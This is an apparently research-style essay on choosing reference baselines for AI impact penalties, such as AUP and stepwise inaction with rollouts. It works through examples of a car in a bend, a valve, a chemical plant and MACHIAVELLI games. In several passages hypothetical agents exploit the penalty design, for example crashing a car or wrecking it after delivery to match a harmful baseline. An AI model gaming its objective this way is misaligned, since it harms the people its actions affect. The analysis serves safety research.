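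Looking further ahead does not help the agent. At λ = 0.1, every step in the lane has a net reward of −0.7, which adds up to −7 over an endless trip with a discount factor of 0.9. A crash ends the trip, which also stops the penalties.

The designer could deduct task reward for crashing. At λ = 0.67, the deduction would have to exceed about 9.9 before the car stopped choosing to crash, and the car would then brake instead of keeping its lane. This prevents crashes because the designer thought of them, but an impact penalty is meant to cover harms that nobody listed.

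The problem gets worse as the crash destroys more value. If letting go leaves only 0.05 of each goal, the scale shrinks to 0.1 and the scaled penalty for keeping the lane rises to 179. If the crash ends all value, the scale is zero and the penalty is undefined. Turner and colleagues also allow dividing by the penalty of a mild action instead, which avoids the division by zero. With braking as the mild action, the scaled penalty for keeping the lane is 17/16, or about 1.06. Letting go still has no penalty, so the car crashes once λ exceeds about 0.94.

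Some penalties, including relative reachability and the penalty of Tong and colleagues, count only losses. They assign zero to all three actions, because none leaves the car less able to pursue either goal than a wreck would. The agent no longer has a reason to crash, but it could also scrape a row of parked cars without penalty, as long as its car remained better able to pursue both goals than a wrecked one.

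### A valve that cannot close

The choice of reference can be arbitrary even when every action is harmless. Suppose a controller sets a valve that divides a stream between two fields and has no closed position. Setting A sends all the water to the east field, B sends it all to the west field, and C sends nine tenths east and the rest west. If one auxiliary goal measures the water in the east field and the other measures the water in the west field, the Q-values are (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B and (9, 1) for C.

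The unscaled penalty for C is 1 + 1 = 2 relative to A and 9 + 9 = 18 relative to B. The scale is 10 in both cases.

Suppose C earns a task reward of 1 and the other settings earn nothing, perhaps because a few plants in the west field need watering. At λ = 0.67, a controller with A as its reference chooses C, which scores 0.87. If only the reference changes, from A to B, C scores −0.21. The controller then chooses B, which sends all the water west and dries out the east field.

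Neither A nor B is closer to inaction than the other. The designer could use "leave the valve where it is" as the reference, but that protects whatever setting the last operator happened to choose.

### Inaction at speed

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, one under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. In a task that needs continuous control, such as driving on a highway, doing nothing may not be safe. They consider the stepwise inaction baseline especially problematic in such tasks, because the inaction begins from the previous state, when the car is already moving.

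The inaction baseline seems safer if the car starts out parked, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it fails if the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash. Ten minutes later, the baseline state therefore contains a wreck some distance back along the road, and a car that is still driving safely counts as a large deviation. As with the vase on the conveyor belt, the agent could deliver its passenger, collect the reward and then wreck the car to bring the world closer to the baseline.

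An agent's own earlier action can also make the no-op dangerous. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Victoria Krakovna's forum name) describes an agent that earns a reward for driving a car to the far end of a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the no-op keeps the car moving at a constant speed. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light, and the car will hit them if the agent takes the no-op.

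When the agent accelerates, the stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes it for the predicted collision, whether or not it later stops. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on adds no penalty, but stopping probably does. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly because in its comparison world the car never left its starting point and the pedestrian is unharmed.

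In the comments, the user adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should also evaluate its baseline, since the default outcome is sometimes bad, such as a pedestrian being killed. Vika replied that the baseline describes what happens by default so that the penalty can exclude changes the agent didn't cause. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures are generally meant to avoid.

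Lindner and colleagues also want the baseline to be safe, and they seem to be right. Comparing against a harmful default can still filter out changes that the agent didn't cause, but once λ is large, the agent carries out that default itself.

Overman and Bayati deal with the issue by assuming that the reference action causes no loss in any state. Their method adjusts λ while the agent runs:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

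Here $\ell_t$ is the loss just observed, between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the average loss the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the step size. Losses above $\alpha$ raise $\lambda$ and move the agent towards the reference action. If the reference action is not harmless, this adjustment makes things worse.

Suppose the car from the table starts with λ at 0, a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, which is what Overman and Bayati used for the MACHIAVELLI games. A single loss of 1 on the first step, from any cause, raises λ to 0.095. This is above 1/17, so the car lets go of the controls at its next decision. The resulting crash counts as another loss and raises λ again. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that specifying a baseline is "non-trivial in some domains".

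Lindner and colleagues called the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that has to be solved before impact penalties can be used there. Experts can sometimes write a safe policy by hand, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Later work on related questions has mostly assumed a safe baseline or kept the no-op:

- Naiff and Goel still listed the car in a curve as a problem in 2023.
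- Tong and colleagues kept the stepwise no-op in 2025.
- Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe policy to decide how far a new, untested policy may depart from it at a given level of risk. The user has to supply the safe policy.
- *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* prices each action against a "contractually fixed safe default", which leaves the choice to whoever writes the contract.
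- Marklund and colleagues still describe a scenario without any action by the agent as the usual baseline for side effects.

These assumptions are reasonable where a safe default exists. They don't help an engineer find one for a car at speed.

### A jump without a landing

Rollouts create another problem, because the simulated agent takes only no-ops after its first action. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent can then jump but cannot plan its landing. The penalty treats the jump as a fall. The same would happen with changing lanes or carrying a hot pan, which are safe to finish but dangerous to stop halfway.

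Rollouts also change the penalties in the lane example. Krakovna and colleagues give each branch a rollout value, which is a discounted average of the values of the states it passes through:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big)$$

Here $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops starting from $s_t$, and $V_x$ is the value of a state for auxiliary goal $x$. The penalty compares the rollout values of the branch where the agent acted with those of the branch where it did nothing.

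Suppose the Q-values in the table are the values of the states the actions lead to, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose also that braking stops the car within one step, and that a moving car is wrecked after one no-op. If the agent keeps its lane and then does nothing, the car survives one step longer than if the agent had done nothing from the start. The two branches differ only in the first term of the sum, so the penalty falls from 17 to 1.7. If the agent brakes, the car stays safely parked through every later no-op, so the branches differ in every term and the penalty remains 16.

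The penalty for stopping the car is now more than nine times the penalty for driving on, which fits Vika's expectation that the agent in the red-light example would probably be penalized for stopping. Letting go still has zero penalty, so the car crashes once λ exceeds about 0.59.

Leaving out rollouts would hide delayed effects again, as it did when AUP failed the off-switch test. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction, so that the rollout after a jump includes the landing. But the policy changes during training, so the penalty for the same jump would change too.

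Naiff and Goel discuss comparing a whole multi-step plan with doing nothing for the same period. This would also count the jump and landing together. But it gives the agent an incentive to offset its effects within that period, and it misses harm that appears afterwards. The comparison branch still consists of no-ops, so for a car at speed it ends in a crash.

### Chaotic environments

Lindner and colleagues also describe an "inaction incentive" that can arise even when the no-op is harmless. In a chaotic environment, small disturbances grow into large differences. A robot that crosses a yard disturbs the air, which may change the weather weeks later. A penalty based on a detailed comparison with what would have happened had the robot stood still will be large for almost anything the robot does.

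The agent does nothing unless λ is small. If λ is small enough for the agent to act, the penalty may not prevent serious side effects, because it doesn't distinguish them from ordinary chaotic changes.

How much this matters depends on which actions the environment is sensitive to. A robot that can't move without a large penalty is useless, but a large penalty for firing a weapon rarely interferes with its work. The problem also grows as the agent gets better at prediction, because a better model of physics lets it detect more of the differences its actions make. Making the agent worse at prediction is a poor solution, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

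Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who wrote an early paper on low-impact AI, recommended describing the world in less detail. A system that forecasts online sales, for example, can use broad totals instead of modelling every customer. Lindner and colleagues reply that chaotic effects such as changes in the weather can still show up in a coarse description. An advanced system might also need to change its description of the world to predict better, and its designers would then lose control over the level of detail.

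Their own suggestion is for the penalty to compare the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions, averaging over disturbances from elsewhere. This would replace the comparison between one actual future and one hypothetical future. Crossing a yard barely changes the chance of rain next month, even if it changes whether it rains on a particular day. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that used this idea.

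Averaging may not remove all the noise. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the SafeLife game, measures side effects by comparing distributions with and without the agent's actions. For the game's randomly changing yellow patterns, the two distributions always appear to differ somewhat, even if the agent doesn't interfere with any yellow cell.

Choosing a safer reference would not remove the agent's incentive to do nothing, because in a chaotic world its actions lead to a different future from any reference. The crash in the lane example does not depend on chaos, since the car's world is completely predictable.

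### Costly inaction and the limits of λ

A null action can be safe but give up a lot of reward. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns a reward proportional to production. The penalty measures the mass of waste released relative to a baseline in which the plant is shut. Shutting the plant harms nobody, but it loses all the output at every step. If a step's output is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, staying shut forever loses 100. The loss can be smaller where the null action still makes some progress, as the least harmful option did in the MACHIAVELLI game.

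Reducing λ gets the plant running again but doesn't make it safe. Suppose two reactions each earn a reward of 10 per step. One releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other 5 tonnes of oxygen. After the penalty they score 10 − 2λ and 10 − 5λ, while an idle plant scores 0. The system chooses the toxic reaction if λ is below 5 and stays idle if λ is above 5, so it never chooses the harmless reaction.

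The deviation measure is at fault here because it counts oxygen and poison by weight. But a harmful reference action makes any such fault harder to avoid, because a λ low enough to allow useful production also allows a harmful effect of the same measured size if the reward is the same.

Turner and colleagues suggest that designers may be able to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent is effective. Naiff and Goel note that this assumes a smooth change from safe and ineffective to effective and harmful, with a usable range in between. That range may not exist or may be unstable, and designers may not notice leaving it if the agent foresees long-term effects that they do not. Lindner and colleagues add that a search in fixed steps can jump from a λ at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe.

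If the no-op is harmful, the search for λ starts from an unsafe point. A designer who tests the car at a high λ will see it crash on the first run.

The lane example also shows why a lower λ is no substitute for a better reference. Give the car a fourth action, scraping along a hedge, with Q-values of 6 and 5 and a task reward of 0.9. Its penalty is 5.5 + 4.5 = 10, against 17 for keeping the lane, because a scraped car is closer to a wreck than an undamaged one. The car's choice now depends on λ as follows:

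| λ | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.014 | Keeps its lane |
| Between about 0.014 and 0.09 | Scrapes along the hedge |
| Above 0.09 | Releases the controls and crashes |

Without the penalty, the car would have stayed in its lane. Changing λ multiplies every penalty by the same factor, so scraping the hedge has a smaller penalty than driving properly for any positive λ. If a designer lowers λ from 0.1 in steps of 0.05, the car crashes at 0.1, scrapes the hedge at 0.05, and keeps its lane at 0, where the penalty has no effect.

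## Choosing or averaging a reference from the available actions

A designer who has no safe no-op can instead choose one of the agent's available actions as the reference in each state, such as staying put for a parked car and following the road for a moving one. Alternatively, the penalty can compare each action with an average over all the available actions, so that nobody has to decide which one is safe.

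### A reference for each state

Overman and Bayati take the first approach, in a method for supervising an AI agent with weaker evaluators. In state $s$ the agent has a short list of candidate actions and gives each a score $U(s,a)$ for how well it serves the agent's own purposes. A rule picks one candidate, $a_0(s)$, as the reference for that state. Several evaluators then score every candidate, and the penalty adds up how far their scores move from the reference:

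$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0(s))\big|$$

The agent takes the candidate with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$ and chooses the reference if there is a tie. An evaluator $q_i$ can be a Q-value (as in AUP), a smaller language model or a hand-written check. Different evaluators can score different actions highest. A candidate has a large penalty if many evaluators score it very differently from the reference, even if they score it higher.

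This fixes the problem in the lane example from the previous section if someone picks the right reference. There the Q-values for the two auxiliary goals were 10 and 8 for keeping the lane, 9 and 8 for braking, and 0.5 and 0.5 for releasing the controls. With braking as the reference, keeping the lane has a penalty of 1 and releasing the controls has a penalty of 16. The car keeps its lane while λ is below 0.2 and brakes above that, so it doesn't release the controls at any positive λ.

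Overman and Bayati suggest three ways of picking the reference: the action that scores lowest on a known measure of harm, the action on which the evaluators' scores vary least, or a designated "do nothing" option. The second needs no measure of harm, but it fails in the lane example. If the two auxiliary goals are the evaluators, their scores differ by 2 points for keeping the lane, by 1 point for braking and not at all for releasing the controls, because a wreck is useless for both goals. The rule therefore makes crashing the reference.

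### How adjusting λ limits the average loss

The rule from the previous section changes λ by $\eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$ after each step. With a target $\alpha$ of 5%, 19 harmless steps cancel one loss of 1, a rate of one violation in twenty steps.

Adding up the updates over the first $T$ steps and rearranging gives an exact expression for the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta\,T}$$

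The average can exceed the target only to the extent that λ has risen since the start. There is a limit to that rise. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the weight beyond which the agent takes the reference action in every state. Once λ reaches $\bar\lambda$, the agent takes the reference, the loss is zero and λ falls again. A single update adds at most $\eta$, so λ never exceeds $\bar\lambda + \eta$ if it starts below that. Putting this into the equation gives the loss bound of Overman and Bayati:

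$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

The argument doesn't depend on how the states arise, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks them. It does assume, as in the previous section, that the reference has zero loss, that every other candidate has a positive penalty, and that there are finitely many states and actions. The penalty has to be positive because no value of λ can discourage the agent from choosing a candidate that all evaluators score exactly like the reference. The agent also has to observe each loss, a number between 0 and 1, immediately after acting.

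The positive-penalty condition is stricter than necessary. Overman and Bayati also prove a version that requires a minimum penalty only for harmful candidates. If each harmful candidate has a penalty of at least $\kappa$, and no candidate scores more than $B$ above the reference on the agent's own score, then the agent does no harm once λ reaches $B/\kappa$. For example, if the agent scores actions from 0 to 10 and every harmful action changes the evaluators' scores by at least 20 points in total, a λ of 0.5 is enough.

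The bound can be loose over short runs. If $\bar\lambda$ is 0.8, λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the second term is $9/T$ after $T$ steps. With a 5% target, the bound is then 14% over 100 steps and about 5.1% over 10,000. If each loss is observed up to $D$ steps after the action that caused it, the bound grows by $D/T$, so a delay of 20 steps adds 20 percentage points over 100 steps. Random errors in observing the losses average out over time, but a systematic error does not.

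The method also controls only an average. It lowers λ after every harmless step, so a long safe period makes the agent more willing to take risks. That is reasonable when violations are small, but a year of safe driving doesn't justify a crash. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Two text games

A test of the method used two of the MACHIAVELLI text games, which have no explicit do-nothing action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games and scored each option from 0 to 10. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as evaluators, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted each option's ethical violations in 13 categories, such as killing, deception and stealing. The option with the fewest violations became the reference, with ties broken at random.

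The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each game.

| Agent | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the reference | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

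The violation rates stayed near their targets in both games. The agents slightly missed the 5% target each time, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs, and this fits the size of the second term in the bound. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned as much reward as the agent with no penalty and committed far fewer violations. Overman and Bayati take this as a sign that ethical play often goes with high reward in that game. It doesn't in *Pendragon Rising*, where the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth.

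The zero in the first row says little about how harmless the reference is. The loss in these tests counts only avoidable violations:

$$\ell(s,a) = \max\{0,\; v(s,a) - \min_{a'} v(s,a')\}$$

Here $v(s,a)$ is the number of violations. The reference is by choice the option with the smallest $v$, so its loss is zero by definition, even if every option in that state involves killing someone. This satisfies the main assumption of the proof without anyone having to find a safe action. (It strains another assumption, because an option with several avoidable violations has a loss above 1. Unless something caps the loss, the 1 in the bound could become as large as 13.)

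Counting only avoidable violations makes sense for a single decision, since the agent can't be blamed for lacking a better option, but it can hide harm over several decisions. Suppose a character promises the same castle to two rivals, and the labelling model doesn't mark the second promise as a violation. When the promises come due, every option betrays one of the rivals, so the betrayal counts as unavoidable. The same problem can arise within seconds when driving a car. Letting go of the wheel for a tenth of a second harms nobody, so a rule based only on immediate harm could choose that action as the reference. By the time the car is leaving the road, no action can prevent the crash, and the loss is still zero. A reference that extends over many steps could account for the crash.

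More fundamentally, the method needs a measure of harm before the agent acts, because without one it could not pick the reference in these games. An agent that had the count $v$ for every option could rule out those with avoidable violations and take the most rewarding one left, without evaluators or λ. The penalty is still useful to someone who tolerates a few violations in return for more reward. But impact penalties were meant to protect against harms that nobody had listed, and these games measure only harms in 13 listed categories. The results show that adjusting λ works when a good reference is available, but not how to find one for a car in a bend.

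### Averages in teams of agents

Averaging over the available actions would avoid that search. The impact penalties described so far compare with one designated action, but the stepwise baseline of Krakovna and colleagues takes its action from an "inaction policy", with the no-op as an example, and that policy could in principle pick at random. Turner and colleagues noted in their 2020 paper that some environments have no no-op and left them to future work. *Standing Still Is Not an Option* (2023) proposes alternative baselines for AUP for the same reason. It argues that assuming a no-op limits AUP to tasks in which doing nothing for one time step is a valuable option.

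Averages over actions have a longer history in research on teams of learning agents. When a whole team receives a single reward, each member has to work out how much it contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A common answer is a difference reward, which compares the team's result with the result if one member had acted differently:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

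$G$ is the team's reward, $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action, and $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions. The default action $c_i$ serves as the no-op. If a team of robots delivers ten crates but would have delivered seven if one robot had stood idle, that robot's difference reward is 3.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe two versions. The "wonderful life utility" uses a fixed default action, as above. An early account, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, explains the name by comparison with a world in which the agent "had never existed". The "aristocrat utility" instead uses an average over the agent's possible actions, weighted as the designer chooses. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, subtracting this average gives each agent the clearest signal about the effect of its own actions. In their test, 100 or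 more agents each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a combined instrument, and the agents that learned from the aristocrat utility did best.

Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari found in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* that doing nothing isn't a particularly good default. They simulated 100 people choosing formats for their home music systems. Each person picked three of four formats and was happier if friends made the same choices and if the music was cheap. One version of the difference reward compared each choice with having no format at all, and another compared it with having all four. Comparing it with all four led to better results for the group. The designers constructed both defaults, neither of which a person in the simulation could choose.

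The problem of choosing a default came up again when researchers moved to neural networks. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, say that a suitable default action can be hard to choose in many applications. They trained teams of units in the video game StarCraft and used an average instead:

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i)\; Q\big(s,(a'_i, a_{-i})\big)$$

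The sum covers every action agent $i$ could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed, and weights each one by its probability under the agent's policy $\pi_i$. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes such an average over the actions that are valid at the time and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

Success in credit assignment is weak evidence that an average would work in an impact penalty. A difference reward subtracts the same reference value from every action's value, so the choice of reference doesn't change how the actions rank, though a poor one makes learning slower or noisier. An impact penalty uses the absolute distance from the reference, so changing the reference can change which action is best. In the lane example, changing only the reference switched the car's preferred action at a high λ from crashing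 to braking.

### Averaging in the lane

To use an average in AUP, the penalty replaces the no-op's Q-value with a weighted sum:

$$\text{Penalty}_w(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - \sum_{a'} w(a' \mid s)\,Q_{R_i}(s,a')\Big|$$

The weights $w$ add up to 1 in each state. Putting all the weight on ∅ gives the original penalty back.

With equal weights on the car's three actions, the average value is (10 + 9 + 0.5)/3 = 6.5 for the first goal and (8 + 8 + 0.5)/3 = 5.5 for the second. The penalty is then 3.5 + 2.5 = 6 for keeping the lane, 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 for braking, and 6 + 5 = 11 for releasing the controls. Crashing, previously the only action with no penalty, now has the largest. With task rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the car keeps its lane while λ is below 0.2 and brakes above that, as it did when braking was the named reference.

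The AUP scale also improves, from 1 when computed from the no-op to 6.5 + 5.5 = 12 when computed from the average. At the default λ of 0.67, the car scores about 0.67 for keeping its lane, 0.52 for braking and −0.61 for letting go, so it drives normally.

Averaging also gives a better result in the valve example, where the Q-values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (9, 1). With equal weights, the average values are about 6.3 and 3.7. The third setting, which sends a little water to the west field, then has the lowest penalty, about 5.3, compared with 7.3 for the first and 12.7 for the second. The designer no longer has to choose between the two fields.

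Comparing with one action drawn at random gives similar results in the lane, with average penalties of 6, about 5.7 and 11. But the penalty for the same action would vary from one step to the next, between 0 and 17 for keeping the lane, and the agent would have to learn from these noisy penalties.

### The list of actions

These results depend on the car's list having exactly three entries. Suppose the programmer lists "release the controls" twice, once as a command to the steering motor and once as a handover to an absent driver. The car itself hasn't changed, but the averages fall to 5 and 4.25, and the penalties become 8.75 for keeping the lane, 7.75 for braking and 8.25 for letting go. Letting go, which crashes the car, now has a lower penalty than keeping the lane.

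The car still brakes at a high λ, because braking has the lowest penalty of the three. Another copy changes that too.

| Times that "release" is on the list | Penalty, keep lane | Penalty, brake | Penalty, release | What the car does at a high λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 11 | Brakes |
| 2 | 8.75 | 7.75 | 8.25 | Brakes |
| 3 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 | Crashes, for λ above about 0.29 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 1.5 | Crashes, for λ above about 0.07 |

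The penalties here leave out the AUP scale. Including it changes the thresholds (to about 2.2 with three copies) but not the order of the penalties.

A car that chooses between steering angles can end up close to the last row without anyone deliberately listing the same action twenty times. In a tight bend, only a few angles keep it on the road, and most of the others lead to about the same wreck. The more finely the programmer divides the steering range, the more of the list consists of crashes. As their share approaches one, the average approaches the value of a wreck, and the penalties approach the 17, 16 and 0 that made the no-op unusable. The same objection applied to Bennett's test for distinguishing doing from allowing.

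The no-op version of AUP doesn't have this defect, because listing an action twice changes neither its own Q-value nor the no-op's. Turner and colleagues criticized a rival idea for a similar defect. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues considered limiting an agent's empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence what happens next. Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about its future observations. Turner and colleagues objected that it is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding".

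Adding an exact copy of an action doesn't change empowerment, because the copy leads to no new outcome, but dividing an action more finely does. A car that can go left, right or straight, with three distinguishable results, has an empowerment of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. Splitting "left" into ten distinguishable angles raises it to $\log_2 12$, or about 3.6 bits, though the car and the road are the same. An equal-weight average is sensitive to both exact copies and finer divisions.

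### Choosing the weights

Merging actions that have the same Q-values for every auxiliary goal would handle exact copies, but not twenty steering angles that wreck the car in slightly different ways. The designer could also merge actions that are nearly the same, but would then have to choose a threshold for similarity, and the penalty would depend on that choice.

Another possibility is to use the point halfway between the best and worst attainable value of each goal. In the lane this gives 5.25 and 4.25, however often the list repeats an action. But an action that is best for every goal is then exactly as far from the reference as one that is worst for every goal, so keeping the lane and crashing both have a penalty of 8.5.

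The problem remains when actions form a continuous range and can't be counted. Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the average from random samples, or using policies for which it has a simple formula, but someone still has to decide how to weight the range. Weighting all steering angles equally, for example, gives a different average from weighting all turning radii equally. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) returns to a single default action, which the system learns during training.

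The same paper points out that the averaged baseline is accurate only if the agent has tried each action often enough in the state concerned. In StarCraft, this means losing some simulated units. A car in a bend would have to try every way of leaving the road, so the training would have to take place in a simulator that models crashes accurately. A penalty based on the no-op needs a good estimate for only one reference action, although in the bend that action also causes a crash.

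Foerster and colleagues weight each action by the agent's own policy, so the average no longer depends on the list of actions. If the policy keeps to the lane nine times in ten, brakes once in ten and never lets go, the average values are 9.9 and 8. The penalties are 0.1 for keeping the lane, 0.9 for braking and 16.9 for letting go. Adding more copies of "release" changes nothing unless the policy starts to use them.

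But with these weights, the agent isn't penalized for its habits, whatever they are. If it always takes the same action in a given state, the average is just the result of that action, so the penalty is zero. A robot that has learned to walk through the vase every time isn't penalized for breaking it, because the average already includes the broken vase.

The car can settle into any of its three actions in this way. Suppose λ = 0.67 and the scale is not used. If the policy always keeps the lane, keeping the lane scores 1 and everything else scores less. If it always brakes, braking scores 0.8, while keeping the lane has a penalty of 1 and scores 0.33. If it always lets go, letting go scores 0 and keeping the lane scores −10.4. Each policy is the best response to the penalty it creates, so which one the car learns depends on how training began.

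Foerster and colleagues mention that earlier researchers avoided the aristocrat utility because of this circular dependence between the policy and the reward. Their method escapes the problem because subtracting the average doesn't change the expected direction in which training moves the policy, taken over the agent's random choices. That argument relies on subtracting the same average from every action's value, so it doesn't carry over to an absolute distance from the average.

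Taking the weights from a fixed outside source avoids the circularity. If recorded human drivers keep the lane in this bend 95% of the time and brake the other 5%, the penalties are 0.05, 0.95 and 16.95, regardless of how the programmer lists the actions or what the agent has learned. This seems to be the most defensible choice of weights, but it gives up most of what made averaging attractive, because the designer now has to supply a policy that behaves sensibly in every state the car might reach.

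### No free action

If one of the available actions is chosen as the reference, at least one action in every state has zero penalty. Usually no action has zero penalty when the reference is an average, because no available action matches the average on every auxiliary goal. In the lane example, averaging with equal weights gave penalties of 6, 5 and 11.

A designer therefore can't say in advance what a very cautious agent will do. As λ grows, the agent moves towards whichever action is closest to the average, and the designer has to calculate which action that is for each state. Overman and Bayati's loss bound also doesn't apply unless the closest action is harmless in every state.

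Penalties that never reach zero also give the agent a reason to end its task early. At λ = 0.25 and without the scale, keeping the lane scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 at every step, or −5 over an endless trip with a discount factor of 0.9. Crashing is better by this measure, since it scores −2.75 once and ends the trip. Braking is better still, because it scores −0.45 and a parked car should have small penalties afterwards, but an aircraft doesn't have this option because it can't stop in mid-air.

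Subtracting the smallest penalty in each state from every penalty in that state would fix this. The penalties in the lane become 1 for keeping the lane, 0 for braking and 6 for releasing the controls, and at λ = 0.25 normal driving earns 0.75 per step. In effect, the action closest to the average becomes the reference for that state, and no one has to specify it. But which action that is still depends on the list of actions. If "release the controls" is on the list three times, the penalties after subtraction are 3.8 for keeping the lane, 2.8 for braking and 0 for releasing the controls and crashing.

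## Using a fallback policy as the reference

A car at 100 km/h cannot stop in one time step. Braking gently at 3 m/s², it needs about nine seconds and 130 meters, so software that acts ten times a second has to issue about ninety commands. The car may also have to signal, find a gap and steer onto the shoulder. Picking the least harmful action separately in each state does not reliably produce such a stop.

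A fallback policy gives an action for every state, so it supplies a whole sequence of actions, meant to keep things safe from the present state onward. For a car, it could be a controlled stop, and for a chemical plant, a shutdown that cools the reactors in the right order.

Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 that inaction can mean following some baseline policy, and then chose the policy that always takes the no-op. They recognized that this choice is a problem on a winding road, where an agent that spills coffee in the car gets no penalty because doing nothing would end in a crash and spill the coffee anyway. They suggested following the road as a better default, but warned that such a default is hard to define without tying it to one task.

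### Replacing the no-op

Let $b$ be the fallback policy and $b(s)$ the action it takes in state $s$. The simplest change to AUP puts this action where the no-op was:

$$\text{Penalty}_b(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,b(s))\big|$$

The scale becomes the sum of $Q_{R_i}(s,b(s))$ over $i$. If the fallback policy sometimes chooses at random, its average Q-value replaces $Q_{R_i}(s,b(s))$, as in the weighted penalty of the previous section.

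In the lane example, a controlled stop begins with braking. With braking as the reference, the penalty was 1 for keeping the lane and 16 for releasing the controls. The scale is now 9 + 8 = 17, and the table also includes the option of scraping along the hedge.

| Action | Task reward | Penalty | Penalty divided by scale | Score at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
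| Brake | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Scrape the hedge | 0.9 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Release the controls | 0 | 16 | 0.94 | −0.63 |

Keeping the lane scores $1 - \lambda/17$, which stays above the 0.8 for braking until λ exceeds 3.4. Above that, the car stops. It doesn't scrape the hedge or let go at any value of λ, whereas it crashed at any λ above 0.09 when the no-op was the reference.

### Using the fallback in rollouts

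This first version uses only the opening command of the fallback's ninety-command stop. Q-values assume ideal driving after that, so with short time steps the penalty compares a tenth of a second of braking with a tenth of a second of another action. The two Q-values will usually be nearly equal.

Rollouts bring them in. The computation has four steps:

1. From the present state, simulate the agent's action in one branch and the fallback's action in the other.
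2. Follow the fallback policy in both branches from then on.
3. At every step of each branch, record how well the agent could still pursue each auxiliary goal, and take the discounted average over the steps.
4. For each goal, take the absolute difference between the branches, and add these differences up.

Let $RV^b_i(s)$ be the rollout value from before, for goal $i$, with the fallback in place of the no-ops. The penalty is

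$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|RV^b_i(s_a) - RV^b_i(s_b)\big|$$

where $s_a$ is the state that the agent's action leads to and $s_b$ the state that the fallback's action leads to.

In a deterministic world a program doesn't have to simulate each branch to the end, because the rollout value of a state follows from that of $s^b_1$, the state after one step of the fallback:

$$RV^b_i(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_{R_i}(s) + \gamma\,RV^b_i(s^b_1)$$

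(The recursion that Krakovna and colleagues print multiplies the second term by $1-\gamma$ as well, which does not agree with their own definition.)

The lane example uses γ = 0.9 and the other assumptions of the earlier rollout calculation. If the car keeps its lane once and then follows the fallback, its value for the first goal is 10 at the first step and 9 at every later step, so the rollout value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. For the second goal, the value is 8 throughout. Braking at once gives 9 for the first goal and 8 for the second. Letting go gives 0.5 for both, because braking doesn't help once the car is wrecked.

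| Action | Penalty, no-op rollouts | Penalty, braking rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Brake | 16 | 0 |
| Release the controls | 0 | 16 |

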